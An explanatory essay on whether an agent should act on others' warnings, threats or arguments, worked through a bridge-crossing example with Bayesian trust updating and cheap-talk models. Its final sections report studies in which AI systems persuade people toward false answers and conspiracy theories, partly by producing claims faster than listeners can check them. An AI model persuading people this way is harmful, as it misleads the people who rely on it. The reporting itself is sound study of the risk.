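# Whether an agent should act on what others tell it when its own model of the world may be wrong

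## What is an agent being asked to decide when another agent warns or threatens it?

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve its goals, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. To choose well, it has to predict the results of its actions, and every agent sometimes predicts wrongly. Other agents may notice this and speak up, as when a neighbour warns that the road ahead is flooded or a rival threatens a price war. Such messages can save an agent from a bad mistake, but they can also be false, and they often come from someone who gains if the agent believes them. Philosophers have studied when one person may rely on another's word, and game theorists have studied when to take a threat seriously. Computer scientists have studied both problems, partly because they now build programs that negotiate with other programs.

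The speaker is the agent that offers a warning, a threat or an argument, and the listener is the agent that must decide what to do about it.

### The bridge and the transition model

A traveller at an old rope bridge can cross the river or take a detour by road. Crossing is worth 10 to the traveller if the bridge holds and −90 if it fails. The detour is safe but slow, and worth 4. After watching a few other people cross, the traveller estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will fail.

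If the chance of failure is p, crossing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. At p = 1% this is 9, well above the detour's 4. The two options are equal when 10 − 100p = 4, which gives p = 6%. Above 6%, the traveller should take the detour.

The traveller's prediction can be expressed in a standard form, as part of a Markov decision process. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) defines this as a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition model P(s, s′, a) giving the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and a reward for each such move. For any state and action, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. At the bridge, the states are "near bank", "far bank" and "in the river", and the traveller's transition model gives crossing a 99% chance of ending on the far bank and a 1% chance of ending in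 the river.

An agent need not store such a table explicitly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a proof that any agent able to reach a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Under the original theorem, if an agent achieves every goal of depth n (roughly, every goal that needs n steps of planning), the error in the recovered model is at most of order 1/√n, so halving that bound takes four times the depth. An agent this competent must therefore have a model, but the model may still contain errors that a warning could correct.

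### Three ways the model can be wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong probability. The traveller has the right list of outcomes but gives the bridge a 1% chance of failing, when it really fails one time in ten. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, call doubt of this kind empirical, because it concerns what is the case, and note that its severity varies. Somebody who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can confidently give heads a probability of one half. Somebody with an unfamiliar coin may settle on the same number with almost no evidence. The traveller's 1% could likewise rest on a thousand safe crossings or on a glance at the planks.

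A wrong prediction can also lead to more wrong predictions. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of a language agent (a program that plans with a language model) that issues a command to open a door and wrongly predicts that the door is now open. If the agent does not check, it plans to enter the next room, and it may keep relying on the same false prediction even after that attempt fails.

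Such errors are common. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, tested how well a range of models could predict what real software would return after an agent's action. The best overall score was 58.71 out of 100, from a model the team had trained for the task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. These scores average marks on five criteria, so they are not the percentage of predictions that were correct. Factual accuracy received the lowest marks of the five, whichever of three models did the marking. No model scored above 38 on predicting the results of web searches.

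An agent's model can also be wrong because it leaves out a possibility. Suppose a dam upstream releases water every day at noon, and the traveller has never thought about dams. Its model doesn't include a flood at all, which is different from giving a flood too low a probability. Bradley and Drechsler trace the distinction to Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice is the one most economists use. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and is about to add a sixth. The cook doesn't know whether the sixth egg is rotten, but does know that it must be either good or rotten. In such a small world, Savage wrote, you can "look before you leap". In a grand world, where nobody can list every contingency in advance, you must "cross the bridge when you come to it".

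Halpern and colleagues model an agent that starts out aware of only some of the states and actions, and can spend time on an "explore" action that may reveal a new action. They regard unknown states as a lesser problem than unknown actions, since an agent that lands in an unfamiliar state with familiar actions can work out what to do next. That seems right for a video game, one of their examples. It is less reassuring for a traveller who doesn't know they could end up in the river until they are in it, and a speaker who knows about the dam has valuable information for that traveller.

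Adding a catch-all entry to the model, "something else goes wrong", doesn't settle what rule the traveller should follow, because the traveller has very little on which to base the entry's probability. Bradley and Drechsler argue that one can often convert doubt about what is possible into ordinary doubt about what is the case, but that this makes the ordinary doubt more severe.

The remaining fault is a wrong belief about what other agents can or will do. A Stanford HAI article on designing decision-making algorithms lists "uncertainty about how others might respond to our actions" separately from uncertainty about the effects of the actions. Suppose a man is sitting by the post to which the bridge is tied. He has a knife and doesn't want anybody to reach the other side, but the traveller takes him for a harmless shepherd.

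In the arithmetic, the man is one more source of failure. If the planks give way 1% of the time, and the man cuts the rope with probability q whenever the traveller crosses, the total chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.99q, which passes 6% once q is a little over 5%. But it would be a mistake to model the man as a bad plank, because a plank's strength does not depend on how the traveller responds to messages. The man may decide whether to threaten, and whether to cut, by guessing what the traveller will do.

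### Warnings and threats

The man at the post might say "cross and I will cut the rope". A passer-by might say "cross and the bridge will fall". Both statements have the form "if you do this, that will happen". *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, by Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, sorts such statements by whether the result is good or bad for the listener, and whether it is something the speaker will do or something that will happen independently of the speaker. This gives four types, shown here with the paper's examples.

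| | The speaker's own act | Not the speaker's act |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad for the listener** | Threat: throw a tantrum and I'll ground you | Warning: open this file and your computer will crash |
| **Good for the listener** | Reward: buy this computer and I'll add some free CDs | Tip: revise the paper and the editor will accept it |

The procedure comes from *Juliet*, by the psychologists López-Rousseau and Ketelaar (2006), and Amgoud and colleagues report that it correctly predicted 92% of human subjects' classifications. In earlier experiments, reported in *If…* (2004, reprinted 2011), López-Rousseau and Ketelaar collected conditional statements of six kinds, including permissions and obligations, and asked other people to sort them. Simple procedures of this sort did about as well as the people. The 92% figure measures how well the procedure predicts the labels people give to statements,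 not whether the statements are true or whether people respond to them sensibly.

Amgoud and colleagues add a condition that the two tests leave out. In a threat, the listener's action must be bad for the speaker, since otherwise the speaker would have no reason to try to prevent it. A warning doesn't require this, although the speaker may well have a stake in the action. They suggest that a warning might seem stronger when the speaker would have profited from the action it discourages, as when a toll keeper warns travellers off his own bridge, but they know of no experiments that confirm this. They also show that a threat becomes a reward if the listener's action is negated and the punishment is replaced with something pleasant. Warnings and tips convert into each other in the same way. But no such change of wording turns a warning into a threat, because the two still differ in whose act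 the result would be.

However, "the speaker's own act" distinguishes a threat from a warning only if it means something the speaker would choose to do. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) repeats an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. If a dancer tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time with the music, he is warning her. If he says he will do it intentionally, he is threatening her.

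To assess the warning, the dancer's partner needs to know how well he dances, but to assess the threat she needs to know what he wants and whether he would go through with it. In general, a warning is a claim about the world whose truth does not depend on what the speaker decides to do next, while a threat is a claim about the speaker's own abilities and intentions. The same article quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who described the difference in terms of games: "a warning does not constitute a move", whereas a threat commits the speaker to a strategy for a later move.

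Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, similarly distinguishes a warning, which reports a situation that exists independently of the report, from a threat, which creates one. A true warning reveals an error that was already in the traveller's transition model, whereas a sincere threat can make a correct model wrong. For example, the rope was safe until the man resolved to cut it if the traveller crossed. A false warning misdescribes the bridge, while a bluff misdescribes what the speaker can or will do.

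Some warnings, like threats, describe what an agent intends to do. In one of Anderson's examples, a speaker learns that a third person plans to beat the listener up if the listener does a certain thing, and tells the listener. This is a warning because the speaker has no part in the plan. Similarly, if a passer-by at the bridge says "that man will cut the rope", the traveller has to judge whether the passer-by is honest and whether the man will go through with it.

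A warning and a threat can also have the same wording. "Step on that bridge and you will drown" could come from an engineer or from the man with the knife. Researchers face the same problem when they label the messages of negotiating programs. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a study of driving programs that bargain with one another, counts "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" as a threat. It does not count mentioning a penalty that the rules impose if talks fail, unless the speaker uses it as leverage. This sensibly refines the two tests, because a speaker who can choose whether the talks fail has some control over a penalty that somebody else carries out.

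### Believing a message and acting on it

"That bridge will fall" is testimony, because the passer-by is asking the traveller to take their word for it. The passer-by could also give an argument, which is a set of premises that support a conclusion: the main cable has rusted through at the post, no cable in that condition can bear a person's weight, and so the bridge will fall. The traveller can in principle check this without trusting anybody, by looking at the cable and thinking about what rust does to steel. Amgoud and colleagues use "argument" more broadly, to include threats and warnings, and call reasons for believing something "explanatory" arguments. The narrower use is more helpful to a listener because it separates what the listener can check from what it has to take on trust. In practice, argument and testimony are usually mixed. If the rust is on the far post, for example, the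 premise about the cable is testimony until somebody crosses to check it.

Believing a message and acting on it are separate steps, whether it comes as testimony or as argument. Suppose that the passer-by looks unreliable, and the warning raises the traveller's estimate of the chance that the bridge will fail only from 1% to 7%. The traveller still thinks it 93% likely that the bridge will hold, and so does not believe the warning. But crossing is now worth 10 − 7 = 3 and the detour is worth 4, so the traveller should take the detour. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* makes the general point that an agent facing uncertainty cannot plan only for the most likely outcome, because a less likely one may be far worse.

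The 6% threshold depends entirely on the payoffs. If crossing is worth h when the bridge holds and f when it fails, and the detour is worth d, the traveller should take the detour once the probability of failure, p, exceeds (h − d)/(h − f), which here is 6/100. If the bridge crossed a shallow stream, a fall would only get the traveller wet. With f at −2, the threshold would rise to 6/12, or 50%, and the traveller could think the warning 40% likely to be true and still be right to cross. If the fall were ten times worse than in the original case, with f at −900, the threshold would drop to about 0.7%. That is below the traveller's own estimate of 1%, so the traveller should take the detour even without a warning.

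A dishonest speaker can exploit the difference between the traveller's possible losses. A traveller who detours when the bridge would have held gives up 6, while one who crosses when it would have fallen ends up 94 worse off than on the road. A rival who wants the bridge to himself therefore only has to raise the traveller's estimate of the chance that it will fall from 1% to just over 6%. The traveller will then take the road, even though he thinks the rival is probably lying.

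## How much should another agent's word change what an agent believes?

How much a stranger's warning should raise the traveller's estimate of the danger depends on how much the traveller trusts strangers. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and their two main positions imply different responses to a stranger's first warning.

### Earned trust and presumed trust

Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argued that people believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and he treated testimony as a kind of evidence whose weight depends on how reliable it has proved in the past. He thought listeners should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or insist too forcefully, or have an interest in what they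 claim.

Philosophers now call this position reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker only if the listener has positive reasons, not based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and has no undefeated evidence that it is false. Global reductionists look for reasons to think that people generally tell the truth, whereas local reductionists look for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

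Under the global version, a listener may need Bill's word to confirm that Alice tells the truth, and Carly's to confirm that Bill does, because nobody has time to check enough of the facts in person. A general record would also be of limited use, since the same friends may be reliable about their taste in music and unreliable about politics. The local version avoids these problems, but it seems too demanding for small children, who learn from their parents long before they could check their parents' record. It also seems to rule out taking directions from a stranger in a foreign city, which most people would think sensible.

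Thomas Reid, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* calls the father of common sense philosophy, thought that people need no more prior justification for trusting testimony than for trusting their eyesight. On his view, humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and they have some sense of when not to believe it. Later anti-reductionists accordingly say that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is an undefeated reason for doubt. Reductionists place a heavier burden on the listener than anti-reductionists do, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*.

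Critics reply that the anti-reductionist rule requires so little of hearers that it permits gullibility. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report and no reason to believe it. Believing it seems irrational, yet the rule appears to allow it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid rule, under which adults, but not young children, need positive reasons to believe what they are told.

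At the bridge, a strict reductionist would say that the traveller should not yet believe the stranger, who has no record of good or bad warnings. The traveller may have noticed that people seldom stop strangers to talk about bridges unless they have seen something wrong, and some local reductionists would count this as evidence, though it is weaker than a record. An anti-reductionist would say that the traveller should believe the warning unless there is a reason to doubt it. The traveller has such a reason, having watched several people cross safely, but a rule that depends only on whether there are reasons for doubt gives no way to weigh those crossings against the stranger's word.

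Both positions are about when a belief is justified, but the traveller can take the detour without believing that the bridge will fall, so the dispute matters less here than it might seem. The traveller needs to know how far to move from 1%, which depends partly on how much to trust the stranger. The two positions are perhaps most useful as advice about that trust. Reid's view favours starting with high trust, while Hume's favours letting the record of similar strangers decide.

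### From a warning to a probability

If the probability that the bridge will fail is 1%, the odds of failure are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule says that a warning multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the warning is if the bridge will fail, divided by how probable it is if the bridge will hold. The traveller should take the detour if the probability of failure is above 6%, or odds of 6 to 94. To raise the odds from 1 to 99 to that level, the warning needs a likelihood ratio of (6/94) ÷ (1/99), or about 6.3.

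Suppose the speaker warns travellers 90% of the time when a bridge is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe, so a warning is 18 times as likely when the bridge is unsafe. If 100 of 10,000 bridges are unsafe, the speaker warns about 90 of them and wrongly warns about 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 warnings are true, so a traveller who fully trusts these figures should raise the estimated chance that the bridge is unsafe from 1% to about 15%, and take the road.

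False alarms matter more here than missed dangers. If the speaker caught every unsafe bridge instead of 90%, the traveller's estimate would rise only to 17%. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 27%. If the speaker warned about more than about 14% of safe bridges, the ratio would drop below 6.3 and the traveller should cross.

Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. The bridge warning fails this test, because a false alarm in this example is 5.5 times as likely as a true one. The test seems fair for deciding what to believe, but not where to walk.

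The same arithmetic applies to a known rival. Somebody who wants the bridge to himself will warn the traveller whether or not it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 1%. The false warning works only on a traveller who thinks the speaker might be honest. Most travellers will think so, because they have no easy way to tell a rival from a helpful engineer.

### When the listener doubts the speaker

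*Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives a rule for this situation. The speaker claims to be a certain kind of source, here one with the 90% and 5% figures. The listener's trust, τ, is the probability it assigns to the messages being produced as the speaker claims. It assigns the remaining 1 − τ to an alternative account of how they are produced. If a warning has probability σ on the speaker's account and ρ on the alternative, the listener applies Bayes' rule as though the warning's probability were τσ + (1 − τ)ρ.

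In one of their examples, the alternative is a strategic speaker, who sends whichever message supports the conclusion they want the listener to reach, regardless of the truth. The rival is such a speaker and always warns. With trust of 0.8, the probability of a warning is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 if the bridge is unsafe, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 3.8, so the estimated probability that the bridge is unsafe rises to only 3.7%, and the traveller should cross. With trust above about 0.90, the traveller should not cross.

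| Trust before the warning | Estimated chance of failure after it | Trust after the warning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.4% | 1.00 | Detour |
| 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.53 | Detour |
| 0.90 | 6.0% | 0.34 | Almost equal |
| 0.80 | 3.7% | 0.19 | Cross |
| 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.06 | Cross |

Trust falls so steeply because the rival always warns, while the honest speaker, who meets mostly safe bridges, warns only about 6% of the time. A warning is therefore evidence that the speaker is the rival. The traveller's final estimate is an average of the estimates for an honest speaker and a rival, weighted by the new level of trust. If trust starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.19, and the final estimate is 0.19 × 15.4% + 0.81 × 1%, or 3.7%.

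Greater expertise can't fully make up for low trust. If the speaker claims to warn about every unsafe bridge and no safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − τ), which is only 5 when trust is 0.8. The estimate that the bridge is unsafe reaches 4.8%, and the traveller should still cross. A warning from a second stranger would help more than greater expertise in the first. Two warnings from speakers with the original figures, each with trust of 0.8, have a combined ratio of nearly 15 and raise the estimate to 13%. This assumes that the two speakers are independent, but a determined rival might arrange for an accomplice to give the second warning.

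Noor and Yang depart from the standard Bayesian account in how they treat surprise. If the listener trusts the speaker completely, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A taciturn speaker who warns about 9% of unsafe bridges and 0.5% of safe ones has the same ratio of 18 as the talkative speaker in the example, and a fully trusting traveller would reach 15% in either case. With trust of 0.95 and the same suspicion of a rival, the talkative speaker's warning still gives 8.6%, but the taciturn speaker's gives only 2.4%. A speaker who really was that taciturn would rarely give a warning, so hearing one makes the traveller more inclined to suspect a rival in disguise.

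Their example is a text message that appears to come from a sibling and asks for money. If the sibling often texts, the message is probably genuine. If the sibling nearly always phones, the listener may reasonably suspect a scam and refuse, even if the request, once known to be real, would be equally good evidence of need. But they note that an unusual text can also have the opposite effect, because it might suggest an emergency. In the bridge example, suppose the alternative is a quiet person who warns about half of all unsafe bridges and never about a safe one. With trust of 0.95, the talkative speaker's warning then gives 16% and the taciturn speaker's gives 19%. So a listener who notices that a message is odd also has to ask what else would have produced it.

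When a listener suspects that the speaker may be a rival, the listener tends to disbelieve true but surprising warnings. The perfect speaker again starts with trust of 0.95. If the listener thought the danger had a probability of 1%, the warning raises this to 17%, and trust falls to 0.16. If the listener thought the probability was one in 10,000, the warning raises it only to 0.2%, and trust falls to about 0.002. The speaker is equally honest and accurate in both cases. Hume described a similar case, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", since nothing in a hot country resembles water turning suddenly hard, although the prince was wrong. Any listener who guards against liars in this way will sometimes dismiss an honest speaker, and will do so more often when the news is less expected.

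Misplaced suspicion can also make the traveller's estimates too low on average. Suppose the speaker is honest, but the traveller starts each journey with trust of 0.8. The traveller discounts warnings but takes silence at full value, because a rival would never have kept quiet, so silence lowers the estimate to 0.1%. Over many bridges, counting both warnings and silences, the traveller's estimate averages 0.3% when the true figure is 1%. Noor and Yang prove general results of this kind. They also show that a listener who merely suspects a source of being less accurate than it claims will tend to drift towards what they were already fairly sure of. For example, a student who is confident in their research and half doubts their adviser's judgement will take criticism as a sign that the adviser is unreliable.

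Some evidence suggests that people update roughly this way. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which subjects changed their minds less, on average, when a signal was rarer under both possibilities, even though its likelihood ratio stayed the same. In another, by Hu (2026), 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the source they had been given.

Noor and Yang give a reason to think such people could be rational, even though they may seem bad at applying Bayes' rule. Their argument starts from a principle of consistency. If a listener would prefer the road after the same warning from either of two kinds of source, the listener should also prefer it when a coin toss decides which source is speaking. Someone who violates this principle can lose money for nothing by paying a small fee to swap options before the toss and then swapping back after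 it. Noor and Yang prove that a listener who obeys this principle and a few other standard ones, but does not completely trust the source, must update by mixing the stated source with a fixed alternative.

Noor and Yang's rule requires the listener to fix a level of trust and an alternative, and to use the same ones whatever accuracy the speaker claims. This is a sensible defence against adjusting one's trust to suit one's conclusions. But a stranger who claims never to raise a false alarm may deserve less trust because of that claim, and Noor and Yang acknowledge that their rule applies only where the speaker's credibility doesn't vary with the claim.

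### What a biased speaker can convey

The strategic speaker in Noor and Yang's example aims its messages at listeners who take them at face value, and does not adapt to suspicious ones. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when speaker and listener each anticipate the other, and sending a message does not itself affect the speaker's payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

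The speaker need not be an enemy. Suppose a warden knows how weak the bridge is, and the traveller must decide what fraction of a heavy pack to leave behind. Let t, between 0 and 1, be the best fraction for the traveller, who doesn't know t and considers every value equally likely. The warden has to repair the bridge, so would prefer the traveller to leave slightly more, t + b, where b is the warden's bias. If the traveller leaves y, the traveller's loss is (y − t)² and the warden's is (y − t − b)². Each knows the other's aims.

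The warden won't keep reporting exact figures honestly if the traveller believes them. A warden with a bias of 0.1 who knew that t was 0.3 would say 0.4, and the traveller would learn to stop believing exact figures. But a vaguer report can remain both honest and believed. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) derives the simplest version, in which the warden says only whether the damage is "light" or "heavy".

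Let c be the value of t at which the warden switches from one word to the other. A traveller who hears "light" knows that t lies between 0 and c, and does best to leave the midpoint, c/2. After "heavy", the best choice is (1 + c)/2. For the warden to switch honestly at c, the two results must be equally good for the warden when t = c, so the warden's ideal, c + b, must lie halfway between them. This gives c + b = c/2 + 1/4, or c = 1/2 − 2b.

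With a bias of 0.1, the warden says "light" when t is below 0.3 and "heavy" otherwise. The traveller leaves 15% of the pack on hearing "light" and 65% on hearing "heavy". A warden who knows that t is 0.25 would like the traveller to leave 35%, but has no word for that. "Heavy" would overshoot this ideal by 30 percentage points, while "light" falls short by only 20, so the warden tells the truth and says "light". The traveller's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the two couldn't communicate, so a moderately biased adviser removes more than 60% of the loss.

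"Light" is the reassuring word and also the more precise one, since it covers less than a third of the range and "heavy" covers the rest. The warden would rather the traveller left more behind, so a statement that leads the traveller to leave less goes against the warden's interest, and the traveller can learn more from it. A listener can apply the same reasoning without doing the algebra. A toll keeper's warning about his own bridge, for example, deserves more weight than the same warning from the owner of a rival ferry.

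As the bias grows, the cutoff falls, and at b = 1/4 it reaches zero. The warden would then say "heavy" whatever the damage, and the traveller would learn nothing. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general rule that the largest number of distinct messages is N when the bias is at least 1/(2N(N + 1)) but below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Three messages therefore need a bias below 1/12, and ten need one below 1/180, so even a small conflict of interest removes most of the detail that an honest conversation could carry. At any level of bias there is also an equilibrium in which the traveller ignores the warden and the warden, knowing this, says nothing useful.

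The limit of 1/4 is specific to this set-up, with evenly spread values and squared losses, and several changes relax it. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show that an unreliable channel can help communication. They describe an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a speaker sends a carrier pigeon in just one of two possible situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If it arrives, the listener knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, the listener can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent, and that doubt can make the speaker willing to send it honestly. In the warden's case, the right kind of noise allows some communication for any bias below 1/2.

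A speaker's dislike of deceiving may help more. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses a related model in which the speaker dislikes leaving the listener with a mistaken belief. In the equilibrium it studies, messages are fully informative if the speaker dislikes this even slightly, and convey nothing if the speaker doesn't mind. Repeated dealings can also discipline a speaker. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that, however large the speaker's bias, the listener can do better than by ignoring the speaker, even if the parties can agree to abandon punishments that would hurt them both.

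A stranger at a bridge has few of these restraints. Talking takes no effort, and the two will probably never meet again. The traveller may not know the stranger's bias, whereas the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the speaker's bias exactly. So it is worth asking who gains if the traveller turns back, and whether anybody nearby would remember a lie.

### What the speaker is in a position to know

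A speaker with no motive to mislead can still be wrong. A nervous passer-by who thinks every old bridge is about to fall will warn every traveller, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the rival's. A penalty for lying might silence the rival, but it wouldn't stop the passer-by, who isn't lying.

Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, has the listener model the speaker's accuracy and sincerity separately. Accuracy is how well the speaker's beliefs track the world, and sincerity is how well the speaker's messages track those beliefs. In his example, a friend named Joe announces on a mild morning in Palo Alto that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside. Joe may be inaccurate because his weather app is set to Chicago, or insincere because he is a prankster. If he is putting on shorts at the time, his clothes are better evidence of what he believes than his words are.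 Likewise, a traveller who is told that a bridge is unsafe might wait to see whether the speaker walks across it.

Gmytrasiewicz's listener also considers what Joe stands to lose. Joe may enjoy the joke, but if his victim can retaliate or stop believing him later, he has a reason to be honest, and the victim has a reason to trust him. If the victim won't have that chance, he may do better to check the temperature before getting dressed.

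A speaker's accuracy also varies by subject, and a single message may cover several subjects. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) describes a doctor who tells a patient that the patient has a throat infection and that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. The patient should presumably accept the diagnosis and ignore the claim about the jewel. Hunter turns this into a two-step procedure. The listener first groups together possible states of the world that the speaker can't be relied on to tell apart. The doctor can distinguish sick from healthy but not real diamonds from fake ones, so "sick with a diamond" and "sick with a fake" go in the same group.

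The listener then widens the message to cover every state in any group the message overlaps, so "sick, with a fake diamond" becomes "sick". The listener revises its beliefs to fit the widened message while changing as little else as possible, and the patient ends up believing that they are ill and that the diamond is real. The listener accepts the whole message if the speaker can tell all the states apart, but learns nothing if the speaker can't tell any apart, because every message then widens to cover all of them.

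Sorting states is more flexible than listing the subjects on which a speaker is trusted. As Hunter points out, a doctor might be an expert on lung infections in factory workers but not in astronauts. However, the basic version has no degrees of trust, so two trusted speakers who contradict each other leave the listener with no possible state. Hunter fixes this by replacing the groups with distances between states. A larger distance means more trust in the speaker's ability to tell the two states apart, so the more trusted report prevails. He is mainly concerned with expertise, and says that dealing with deceit would require additions to the model.

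All-or-nothing filtering can also discard weak evidence that ought to change a decision. Suppose an engineer tells the traveller that the cable is sound but that the man by the post means to cut the rope. The traveller had put the chance that the man would cut it at 4%, and has no reason to think engineers are good judges of strangers. Under Hunter's basic procedure, the traveller would accept the part about the cable, keep the 4% estimate, and cross. But if the engineer is only twice as likely to form this impression when the man means to cut the rope as when he doesn't, the estimate should rise to 7.7%, and the traveller should take the road.

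## When is a convincing argument a reason to act?

A traveller who gives a stranger's word little weight may still listen to the stranger's reasons, because the traveller can judge the premises and the reasoning without relying on the stranger. This works only if the traveller is good at judging arguments. Otherwise, the traveller's feeling of being convinced may be no more reliable than the stranger's word.

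### Being convinced as evidence

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, describes how he came to distrust the feeling of being convinced. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a pseudohistorian of the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, some of them almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, whose theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these convincing arguments had to be wrong, so he gave up judging them and accepted the views of professors of archaeology.

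He treats the listener's feeling of being convinced as evidence. Its strength is a likelihood ratio, which is how often true arguments convince the listener divided by how often false ones do. If both convince the listener equally often, the ratio is 1, and the listener shouldn't change their estimate, however good the argument sounds. A traveller who would believe any fluent talk about cables should keep their estimate of the chance of failure at 1%.

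Most listeners do a little better than this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then had them discuss some of their answers with an AI or human advisor assigned to defend a particular answer. When the advisor disagreed with the person, AI advisors won the person over 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones, a ratio of 1.14. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a ratio of about 2.

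At the bridge, a ratio of 1.14 would raise the estimate from 1% to 1.1%, and a ratio of 2 would raise it to 2%. The road becomes the better choice only at a ratio of about 6.3. Bridges may be easier to judge than quiz questions, but they would have to be much easier before the traveller had good reason to change route just because an argument was convincing.

The ratio also depends on what the listener already knows. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident in their original answer gave it up about as often for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (83%). Among people who were 90% confident, the figures were 60% and 77%. So listeners who know little about a subject, and most need advice, learn almost nothing about whether an answer is true from being persuaded of it.

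Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks that people who never learn to distrust convincing arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that some basic belief is wrong.

Refusing to act on anyone's warning would lead to large losses at the bridge. A warning from the honest speaker described earlier raises the chance of failure to 15.4%. Crossing is then worth −5.4 and the road is worth 4, so a traveller who ignores the warning and crosses does 9.4 worse on average than one who takes the road. Ignoring a speaker whose ratio is 1 loses nothing. A sensible policy therefore has to distinguish between speakers and between subjects.

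One useful distinction is whether the people in a field find and punish its errors. Alexander thinks doctors are right to ignore many exciting new studies, because so many studies turn out to be wrong and because medicine has institutions that sift the results. A listener who waits for a claim to survive this process benefits from other people's checks.

Individuals need something similar to learn whom to trust. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI advisor argued against an answer that participants had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. Some participants had learned the correct answer after each of four earlier conversations. Of these, 67% gave in to an advisor that had always been right before, and 21% gave in to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback helped people judge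 the advisor, but it also made them more likely to give up a correct answer when the advisor had a perfect record.

### Where persuasive power comes from

A skilled speaker can make a weak case sound strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems still shifted people's attitudes about 6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

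The AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to have come from how much they could write. An AI system's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI speakers, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

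The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up. It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that persuades a particular listener, or people might treat the list's length as a sign of a strong case. In any of these cases, a speaker with a false conclusion can gain by making claims faster than the listener can check them.

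The effect extended to actions. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. The effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this later decline is little help to a traveller who has to choose a route today.

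*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compares arguments for true and false conclusions. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI system argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger.

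Very large changes in belief were somewhat better evidence. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. That ratio, about 2.3, is still well below 6.3.

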